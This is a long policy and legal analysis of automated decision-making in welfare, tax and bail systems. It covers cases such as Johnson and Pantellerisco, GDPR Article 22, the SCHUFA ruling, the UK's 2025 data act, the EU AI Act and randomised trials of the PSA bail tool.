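Parents whose losses exceeded the standard award can now either list their losses on a government website and expect an offer after about a month, or tell their story to a foundation that sets an amount, which takes about three times as long. Both routes use the same principles, yet four out of five parents choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some may expect more money from it, or distrust a government website after what happened to them. But the choice also fits the old argument that a hearing has value for the person regardless of the result.

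In September 2026 the foundation was completing about 300 claims a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. The work will probably run past that date, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, does not want a delay and told parliament that an extra year would cost about €200 million. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that a bill sent to parliament in October would clarify the steps and time limits for municipal support.

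The state's liability may also grow. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that a court in The Hague ruled in November 2026 that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother, because it could have foreseen that years of recovery would harm them. The ruling concerns one family, but three members of parliament have already asked the government about it (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

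### Policies and the duty to listen

English law has long dealt with officials who apply a policy without exceptions. In the 1960s the British Oxygen Company spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. A ministry could make grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. The company argued that the rule was meant to exclude trivial purchases and should not apply to one worth millions of pounds.

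In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords held that a ministry with many applications to handle may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it is willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". An authority that refuses to listen is fettering its discretion, and a court can set its decision aside. Applicants have a right to have somebody consider an exception, but no guarantee of getting one. British Oxygen lost because the ministry had considered its argument and rejected it.

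Software can cause an agency to breach this rule in a way that a written policy usually does not. An official with a policy manual can at least read a letter and ask a manager what to do. If a program has no place to enter the letter and nobody has permission to change its output, the agency cannot take the letter into account even if its staff want to.

Staff sometimes make exceptions anyway. Carney describes how welfare software in Ontario displaced caseworkers as decision-makers, and how they used complicated workarounds to recover some of their discretion. These workarounds may help claimants whose caseworkers are skilled and sympathetic. A claimant with a less resourceful caseworker gets the standard result, and neither of them can point to a rule that entitles the claimant to anything better.

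It is hard to tell how often the duty to listen leads to an exception. When an official grants one, no court judgment results, so the reported cases are mostly about refusals.

The duty applies only where an official has discretion, and many benefit rules give officials none, for example by fixing the amount exactly. A claimant then has to challenge the regulations, or the minister's refusal to change them, and show that no reasonable minister could have acted that way. English judges call such a decision irrational, and they rarely find one.

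### When payday moves

The courts had a chance to apply that test to an automated system in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The software receives wage data from the tax authority and calculates the benefit separately for each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers had monthly salaries, but their employers paid them early when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday. If payday was near the end of an assessment period, this could put two salaries in one period and none in the next.

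The calculation treated such a person as if her income had doubled and then disappeared. Suppose a mother earns £1,000 a month. She can earn £200 in each period before her benefit falls, and she loses 63p of benefit for every pound above that. These figures are close to those in force at the time.

| | First period | Second period | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One salary in each period | £504 | £504 | £1,008 |
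| Both salaries in the first period | £1,134 | £0 | £1,134 |

She loses £126 because she has no earnings in the second period, so her £200 allowance goes unused. Her income also swings from month to month, which makes it hard to budget for rent and bills.

The Department for Work and Pensions argued that exceptions would undermine a system designed to run automatically. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that the department had read its regulations correctly, so the software was applying the law as written. But it held that refusing to solve the problem was irrational. The effect was arbitrary and served no purpose of the scheme. It also gave people a reason to choose a job by its payday, although the government had designed Universal Credit to encourage work. The court thought the department could deal with such a specific problem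 without giving up automation.

The government amended the regulations in November 2020 to let officials move a salary into a different assessment period. This is better than four individual exceptions because it also helps people who never went to court. But it covers only the problem the four women identified.

Sharon Pantellerisco's problem looks very similar. She was a single mother who worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, and her employer paid her every four weeks. Britain caps the total benefits of households with low earnings. A claimant was exempt from the cap in any assessment period when she earned at least a month's wages for 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. At the 2019 rate of £8.21 an hour, that was £569. Her wages for four weeks came to £525.

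She therefore fell £44 short in 11 of the year's 12 periods and met the threshold only in the one with two paydays. Someone who worked the same hours at the same hourly rate but was paid monthly would have been exempt from the cap all year.

The High Court found this irrational, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *R (Pantellerisco) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*. It held that the department could reasonably choose a simple test based on wages received each month, which software could apply to everyone, even though the test treated some people harshly. A remedy for Pantellerisco would have meant departing from basic features of the design, whereas *Johnson* had concerned a narrow anomaly.

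The distinction is not very convincing arithmetically. Multiplying four-weekly pay by 13 and dividing by 12 gives the monthly equivalent, which in Pantellerisco's case is exactly £569. The department would have needed reliable information about how often every claimant was paid, which may be hard to get. Still, she was hardly an unforeseeable exception, since many employers pay every four weeks. When a problem affects more people, a department can more easily present it as part of the design, and a court seems less likely to call it irrational.

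Pantellerisco could ask her local council for a discretionary housing payment, which exists partly to help people affected by the cap. But councils have limited budgets for these payments and can refuse them, so she would have been replacing an entitlement with a payment she might not get.

The two cases also differ from a bail hearing in what the claimant can achieve. About two years after the women's problems began, the judges in *Johnson* decided whether a minister could defend a general rule. They did not recalculate any woman's benefit because of her circumstances.

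### Hardship clauses

Legislators can avoid part of this difficulty by adding a hardship clause, which lets an official depart from the rule when the ordinary result would be seriously unfair to a particular person. Such a clause would help a claimant like Pantellerisco, whose case the software handled correctly under the regulations.

In 2020 the Netherlands added a hardship clause to its benefits law and a power to reduce the amount reclaimed from someone when the full amount would be disproportionate. In 2022 the Council of State announced that it would review more closely whether official decisions of all kinds are proportionate. Under these changes, a parent who cannot prove the last €500 of their childcare payments should no longer have to return €10,000.

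Such a clause works only if an official learns about the hardship, recognises it as serious enough and is willing to defend the decision to a manager. Vague wording makes each of these steps harder, as Idaho's undefined "health and safety" test did. But a very precise definition will leave out any hardship the drafters did not think of.

A hardship clause is also the wrong remedy for someone who owes nothing. Throughout the Robodebt years, Australian law allowed officials to waive a benefit debt in special circumstances. For the man in the example, asking for a waiver would have meant asking to be excused from a debt he did not owe. He needed an official to correct the income figures.

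The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, describes several smaller forms of the same idea in recent Dutch practice. Until this year, the benefits office could refuse a personal repayment plan to a parent with a benefit debt who owned a home, because it expected them to use the home's value first. Since July 2026, it can offer a longer plan if turning the home into cash would be unreasonably burdensome.

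The office has also changed how it corrects childcare payments during the year. If a childcare provider's records suggest that the state is paying too much, the office writes to the parent, who has three weeks to stop the reduction before it takes effect. Parents can also change the details back later, but by then they will have received at least one lower payment. Like Robodebt, this process treats silence as agreement. But a mistake does the parent much less harm, because the office is adjusting a current payment using childcare records, and the parent can reverse the change without first proving what happened years ago. The office could isolate the results for only just over 100 people, and their 2024 changes matched the final figures. It expects to send between 5,500 and 9,000 of these letters in 2026.

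The government had also hoped to let people take only 80% of their calculated advance, so that they would be less likely to owe money later. In a laboratory experiment with an adjustable advance, 68% of participants used the option. But the ministry has shelved the pilot, because the option was harder than expected to fit into the existing software systems in a way people would understand, and because other work took priority. The English judges in *Johnson* asked whether this kind of reason was good enough, but no court has done so here.

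These measures have not removed the underlying problem. The ministry acknowledges that recoveries are still numerous and large, and it does not expect a major reform soon. The state expects to pay about €22 billion to more than six million households in 2026. Paying benefits on this scale requires a stable, automated process, and staff handle the cases it cannot process by hand, according to the Eerste Kamer. A power to make exceptions therefore has little effect if there are too few staff to use it.

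### German limits on full automation

Since 2017, German statutes have regulated which decisions an authority may leave entirely to software and when an official must become involved. These rules are separate from the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law.

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the leeway some officials have in judging whether a loosely worded condition applies, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. The restriction avoids the worst form of fettering, in which a program applies one fixed answer to a question the legislature left open.

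Section 24 of the same Act requires an authority that uses automation to consider factual information from the person that matters to the individual case and that the automated process would miss. If a German authority ran a system like Robodebt and a claimant wrote that he had worked only from January to June, the authority would have to consider that statement, even if its software accepted only an annual total.

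Most welfare decisions fall under a separate statute, the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X). Its section 31a contains the same duty to consider individual facts but limits automation less strictly. An authority may fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The section does not mention discretion, although the need to exercise it would normally be such a reason. If a program decides whether a reason exists, it will not pass on an unusual case that it fails to detect.

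The German tax code (AO) lets taxpayers decide whether their case needs an official's attention. Under section 150, if a return could lead to a fully automated assessment, the form must have a field where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should consider. Under section 155, an entry in that field counts as a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers do not have to prove anything first or know how the software works.

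A British case shows what can happen without such a rule. A taxpayer named Tooth entered a loss in the wrong part of his electronic return and explained this in the "white space" for extra information. The Revenue accused him of a deliberate inaccuracy, arguing that a computer reads each box separately, so his explanation elsewhere did not count. As Sales (2023) recounts in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2021 because a document means the same thing whether or not a computer reads it. It took a Supreme Court case to establish that somebody should have read Tooth's note, whereas in Germany an entry in the right field would have sent his return to an official at the start.

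The field could require few staff if few people used it. Suppose that a tax office receives a million returns, that 5% of taxpayers write something in the field, and that each entry takes an official 20 minutes. That is about 16,700 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time staff. If half of all taxpayers wrote something, the office would need more than a hundred staff and would lose much of the saving from automation. Sales describes this as a general tension, since each increase in human involvement reduces both the risk of rigid mistakes and the gain in efficiency.

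However, an official's attention does not guarantee a different result. The German provisions bring information to an official but do not give that official any power to depart from the statute. A taxpayer who reports an overlooked fact can expect a correction, but one who reports that a correct bill will ruin her needs a separate hardship provision, which German tax law does contain. After 2020, Dutch law gave officials the power to depart from the rules, but parents still had to bring their hardship to the attention of someone who would use it. A system that combined a hardship clause with a free-text field would address both problems.

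There seems to be no public count of how many German taxpayers use the field or how often it changes their bill. The tax code also restricts what can be published about the filters that select other returns for checking, in case taxpayers exploit them. The nearest evidence from Britain is a passing remark by Sales about parking fines, which councils issue largely from photographs. Motorists can give special reasons for parking where they did, but they rarely do. Most may have no good excuse, or they may find it easier to pay than to write a letter.

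## Legal rights to human intervention

A German taxpayer who fills in the free-text field gets an official's attention without having to demand it. Elsewhere, people usually have to invoke a right to human intervention, meaning that someone with authority to change the result considers the case before or after an automated decision. The best-known version comes from European data protection law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A European directive extended the idea beyond the courts in 1995, and since May 2018 the right has been set out in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

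### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The software does not have to predict anything, so Article 22 can cover a program that calculates a benefit from a statutory formula as well as one that scores people for fraud.

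Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. European regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds the organisation whether or not anyone complains. On the rival reading, it is only a right that people can choose to exercise, so an agency could automate every refusal until somebody objected.

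An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to make an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It must also explain the procedure it actually applied, a duty the Court of Justice enforced against Dun & Bradstreet. Together, these protections cover much of what a fair hearing requires.

A welfare agency will rarely rely on a contract or consent, because claimants have no contract with it and someone who needs the money for rent can't freely refuse consent. It will usually rely instead on a law that authorises the automation. Article 22 then requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. A recital, part of the regulation's introductory text, lists human intervention among the safeguards for all three exceptions, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding. Whether welfare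 claimants have a right to human intervention therefore depends largely on what their own legislature wrote into the law.

### When an official signs the decision

Article 22 leaves a larger gap for recommendation tools, because it covers only solely automated decisions. Three welfare offices might use the same tool, which recommends refusing 100 applications a week. In office A, the software sends the refusals. In office B, an official opens each file for 20 seconds and clicks "approve". In office C, an official reads each file, phones applicants when something is unclear and rejects the recommendation when it looks wrong.

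Article 22 applies to office A and should also apply to office B, but it does not apply to office C. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the European data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An official who approves every score does not meet this standard.

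An applicant cannot easily tell office B from office C, since both send a letter with an official's name at the bottom. Figures on how often officials follow the tool are of limited help. Suppose that five of the 100 recommendations are wrong and the official in office C catches all five. That official still agrees with the tool 95 times, compared with 100 times in office B. If an auditor picked 20 of office C's cases at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of them showed a disagreement. Records of the time spent are better evidence, but only the agency has them. Reviewing 100 files takes about half an hour at 20 seconds each and 25 hours at 15 minutes each.

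Critics can fairly say that an agency avoids Article 22 by hiring someone to approve decisions with a click. Office C's applicants are still better off than they would be under Article 22, because a person considers their circumstances before the refusal rather than afterwards. But if the official misunderstands a letter, the applicant cannot use Article 22 to demand another person and has to rely on the ordinary appeal.

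### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether someone will repay. A loan applicant rejected by a bank asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. If that had been right, the applicant could not have held either company to Article 22, because the bank could say that an employee had decided.

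On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

The ruling matters for welfare tools because it applies according to how much a score influences a decision, even if an official signs it. If a company sells a fraud score to a benefits office and officials nearly always refuse people with a high score, the company may be making automated decisions about claimants. It would then need to qualify for one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards.

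How strongly an official must rely on the score is unsettled. Relying on it "almost every time" is enough, but a court could set the threshold at 90% of cases or at 60%. A percentage alone is a poor test, as the agreement figures above show, because a good score and a careful official will often agree.

SCHUFA also involved two organisations. An agency that builds its own tool holds both the score and the file, so the claimant knows whom to ask, and the Court's concern about a gap between two bodies is weaker. Still, it would be odd if an agency could avoid the ruling by moving the software in-house.

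Even a claimant who wins on this point may get human intervention from someone who cannot change the final decision. A SCHUFA employee can reconsider the credit score but cannot grant the loan. The applicant has to return to the bank with a better score, and the offer may no longer be open.

The ruling would do little to help a defendant. The separate directive for criminal justice contains a similar restriction, but a judge can say, as Loomis's judge did, that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

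### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

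Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person. This requirement brings the test closer to the SCHUFA ruling, which British courts may consider but do not have to follow. Office B would still fail the test for meaningful human involvement.

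Article 22B still restricts fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. An organisation may make them only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides for it and there is also a substantial public interest. Many decisions on disability benefits would fall under this article. An organisation also may not fully automate a significant decision if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal basis the Act created.

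For every other significant decision, full automation is lawful if the organisation has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides four safeguards under Article 22C. It must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it

Welfare claimants lose one protection under the British rule, because an agency no longer needs special authority to automate a decision. But the four safeguards apply whatever the agency's legal basis, whereas the European text guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent.

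The safeguards in Article 22C set no deadline for the review and do not require the agency to keep paying in the meantime. An agency could stop a benefit, then invite representations and leave them unread for months. In the United States, *Goldberg v Kelly* rules this out for welfare.

Article 22C does not tell the reviewer how to decide. This matters in cases like that of Danielle Johnson, whose Universal Credit was reduced when two salary payments fell in one assessment period. If the new articles had been in force then, she could have demanded human intervention, but the reviewer would have found that the software had applied the regulations correctly. Her payment would have stayed the same because the reviewer had no power to move a salary payment into another period. The amendment of November 2020 helped her because it gave officials that power.

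Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, make regulations declaring that a certain kind of human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. These regulations could set a useful minimum standard, such as requiring a reviewer to read the whole file. The government could also use them to declare that a brief check in its own benefits offices is enough.

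For now, much of the detail has to come from the regulator's guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on a new draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026 and will use the responses to prepare the final text. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, a law firm's summary, reports that the draft covers how to judge cases where automation is one part of a longer process, and has a new section on safeguards. The firm expects the guidance to affect public authorities that use software to decide on eligibility, priority or enforcement. It also advises organisations to check whether their human review is real or whether the process is "effectively automated end to end". Such guidance influences what agencies do, but a court can disagree with it.

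### Police and intelligence services

The 2025 Act added separate rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies to Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, as sections 50A to 50D. These rules use the same test of meaningful human involvement and the same four safeguards, but cover only decisions with an adverse effect. If a decision uses sensitive data, legal authority is enough, and there is no need to show a substantial public interest as well.

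The police can also withhold the safeguards for any of five reasons, including to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect public security. They must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Suppose software automatically put the shoplifter on a list of people to visit at night, and the police had grounds for secrecy. An officer would have to review his case, but he might never learn that the list existed. The officer would decide without hearing from him, and so would probably never see the hospital letter.

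The test is weakest for intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An unused opportunity is enough, so even office B's decisions would not count as entirely automated.

None of these rules helps in an ordinary bail hearing, because a judge who listens to both lawyers and then decides is meaningfully involved. The shoplifter already has what the Act would give him, but he has no way to make the judge look harder at the score.

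### The European Union's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. Under the Commission's version, such decisions "may" be taken in those three situations. The proposal also widened the contract exception, so that an organisation could call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision.

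European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that this turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* warns that automated decisions could become the default in jobs, credit and access to services, with human intervention as a formality. Supporters could answer that the list of permitted situations would stay the same, so the change of wording matters less than it seems. The wider contract exception is harder to defend, because "necessary" means little more than "convenient" if a bank can call automation necessary even when its staff could do the job.

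EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that the first compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had dropped the amendment. In April the Council's presidency put an amendment back in a softer form. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), this version kept the prohibition, the wording about a right and the three exceptions, but moved the point about contracts into a recital.

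The draft of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept that approach. Under its recital, the fact that a human could also take a decision does not stop an organisation from automating it, but the organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The Commission's idea therefore survived, but in a recital, which has less legal force than an article.

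Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but none of it is law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

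The dispute over contracts matters more to people who apply for loans or jobs than to welfare claimants, because welfare agencies rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The drafts leave that exception largely unchanged, so it would still depend on the safeguards each national legislature provides.

### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 directly covers tools that advise people. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide on benefits and some that assess the risk of reoffending or help judges apply the law.

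Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In office B, an official with 20 seconds per file might have all the controls that Article 14 requires but not enough time to use them.

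These are duties on organisations, and Article 14 gives an applicant no right to demand a review. Article 86 does give individuals a right. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers decisions a person made with the tool's help, so it applies to office C, where Article 22 normally does not. But it entitles the applicant only to an explanation, so an applicant who learns that the tool ignored a hospital stay still needs another law to get the decision changed.

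The Act also does not cover some harmful software. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so an income-averaging calculation like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it, although Article 22 could still apply.

A separate part of the Omnibus package delayed these protections because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates come from the compromise text in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council gave its final approval at the end of June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the delay has been in force since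 July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

Article 14 is among the delayed duties. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also delayed, because it is in a different chapter of the Act. But Article 86 applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect until the classification rules apply. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

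### Canada's impact levels and Australia's reform

Canada's federal government bases the level of human involvement a tool needs on how much harm the tool could do. Since 2019, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has covered both systems that make administrative decisions and systems that assist the officials who make them, so a recommendation tool is covered even if an official signs off on the decision.

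A department must fill in a questionnaire before it uses a system. The score, calculated as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II, where the effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the software may decide alone. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, a human must make the final decision.

Setting the threshold by impact resembles Cen and Raghavan's harm test, but it measures the harm of a type of decision rather than the harm to a particular person. A small difference in score can also change whether a human must make the decision. A system that scores 55% is at Level III, which starts just above 50%. If the department takes enough precautions, the questionnaire reduces the score by 15%, which moves the system to Level II. The department may then let the software decide alone, although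 a wrong refusal would hurt a claimant just as much as before.

The directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute, so it gives claimants no new right to demand human intervention. It does require departments to tell claimants how they can challenge a decision. It does not apply to criminal courts or to provincial welfare offices such as Ontario's.

Australia has no general right to human intervention either. Its social security legislation lets the head of the department arrange for a computer to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. This avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, where judges held that an unchecked letter was not a decision. Claimants can ask the agency for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own, whether a person or a program made the original. This protection is formally stronger than Article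 22 because claimants need not prove that the decision was solely automated, but the same kind of review corrected hardly any robodebts.

The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a clearer legal framework in 2023, with plain-language explanations, a clear route to review and publication of the rules that the software applies. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from late 2024 to January 2025. Under a narrower reform that takes effect on 10 December 2026, government agencies and many companies must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that their software makes or substantially contributes to. A claimant will be able to learn from these policies that an agency uses such software, but not what the software did in her case.

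### A second look or an exception

| | Who can invoke it | When it applies | What the reviewer must do | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person facing a solely automated decision, or a score on which the decider draws strongly | The effect is legal or similarly significant. If a statute authorises the automation, it sets the safeguards | Consider the case, with authority to change the result | A second look |
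| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A person facing a solely automated decision | The effect is legal or similarly significant, and the decision dates from 5 February 2026 or later | Intervene if asked, with no set standard or deadline | A second look |
| UK law-enforcement rules | As above, unless the police have grounds to withhold the safeguards | The effect is adverse | Intervene if asked, or reconsider unasked if the police withhold the safeguards | A second look, perhaps in secret |
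| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | A person whom a decision based on a high-risk system harms (Article 86 only) | Probably from 2 December 2027 for benefits and justice | Oversee the system, but not review a case on request | An explanation |
| Canadian directive | Nobody directly, as it binds departments | The system is at Level III or IV | Make the final decision | A human decision, and existing appeals |
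| Australian privacy reform | Nobody directly, as it binds agencies and companies | From 10 December 2026 | Nothing | General information, and existing appeals |

None of these laws entitles anyone to an exception. The European and British articles give a person the right to demand a human reviewer, but only if no human was meaningfully involved in the original decision. The AI Act, the Canadian directive and the Australian reform also cover tools that only advise an official, as most risk scores do, but they entitle the person to less.

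There is a good reason for data protection law to require only a second look, because the same article has to cover banks, employers and benefits offices, and no single rule could state when each should depart from its usual criteria. But a legislature could, without dictating the result, require the reviewer to state in writing whether the person provided a relevant fact that the software had not considered, and whether that fact would change the decision. The reviewer would then have to respond to the hospital letter, and merely repeating the score would not count as a response.

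Human review would help people whose cases the software decided without all the relevant facts, but it would not help Sharon Pantellerisco, who did not get the exemption from the benefit cap because she was paid every four weeks. The software had used every fact that the regulations made relevant. A conscientious reviewer could have read her whole file, agreed that the result was harsh and still confirmed it, because the regulations gave officials no power to treat four-weekly pay as monthly.

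## When judges override bail recommendations

Unlike the officials in Sharon Pantellerisco's case, a bail judge can make an exception for one person. If the shoplifter's lawyer produces the hospital letter, the judge can override the tool's recommendation and release the man on easier terms. Overrides could correct a tool's mistakes in individual cases, but they could also add new ones, because a judge can override a good recommendation as freely as a bad one.

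### Why court records cannot show who was right

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people, but the judge detains 20 of them. Police later arrest eight of the 80 who were released. To assess the overrides, we would need to know how many of the 20 detained people would have been arrested if released. The number might be ten if the judge was good at judging risk, or about two if the judge picked people at random, but the court's records would look the same in both cases.

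A judge's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. It hides mistaken detentions much more than mistaken releases. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and that person commits a robbery, the mistake is obvious, but nobody learns that a detained defendant would have come to every hearing.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

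Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only if the number ended in an even digit. The printout gave the PSA's scores, a recommendation and the criminal record behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes also described the defendant's job, family and time in the community, none of which the PSA considers.

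The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before going home. Some people pay cash bail, so it does not always mean detention.

Randomisation avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 cases. Each half should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, although nobody knows that number. If judges without the PSA give signature bonds to 560 people who then stay out of trouble, and judges with it give them to 580, the PSA has spared about 20 people needless cash bail. This estimate doesn't depend on the unknown number. If that number is 750, needless bail fell from 190 cases to 170, and if it is 700, from 140 to 120.

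Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests. The counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper show how often the judge and the tool agreed:

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool suggested cash bail, judge required none | 20.7% | 17.1% |
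| Tool suggested no cash bail, judge required it | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its printout, and showing the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement in cases where the judge saw the printout was therefore probably not deference. Showing it did not significantly change how often the judge made either kind of mistake, requiring cash bail needlessly or giving a signature bond to someone whom police later arrested.

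Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool. This is harder, because the trial included no cases decided by the tool alone. Where the judge required cash bail and the tool would not have, the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. Even so, they found that the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail on more people than the judge did. The judge was clearly better than the tool if one needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in an arrest. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

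The language model Llama3, tested on the same cases, was also harsher than the judge. Much stronger models exist now, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do. But Llama3 had only the facts that the PSA uses, and a better model with the same facts would still lack the information that the defence lawyer had given the court.

These interim data covered about 40% of the trial's cases. The final results are in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Police arrested 28% of people for a new offence when the court had the PSA and 27% when it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

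The court became stricter with some people. Among those with a new-arrest score of 5, the shoplifter's score, 58% received a signature bond when the court had no printout, compared with 45% when it had one. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of any effect on crime or attendance. One is that the PSA did not distinguish levels of risk well in Dane County, where people with high missed-court scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

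If that estimate is right, a judge could accept that someone is high-risk and still have a sound reason to override a recommendation of cash bail, because the bail would achieve nothing. The PSA's scores predict what people will do after release, not whether cash bail would help.

### Utah's decisions without a hearing

In a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, judges were often harsher than the tool recommended and rarely more lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from the trial. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation still required cash about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who had seen it.

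In Utah the judge makes the first decision from a file, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or a lawyer. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record the judge looks up and, in half the cases, the PSA. The shoplifter could not have presented his hospital letter at this stage, so a judge who departed from the tool's recommendation would have relied mainly on the police account and the record.

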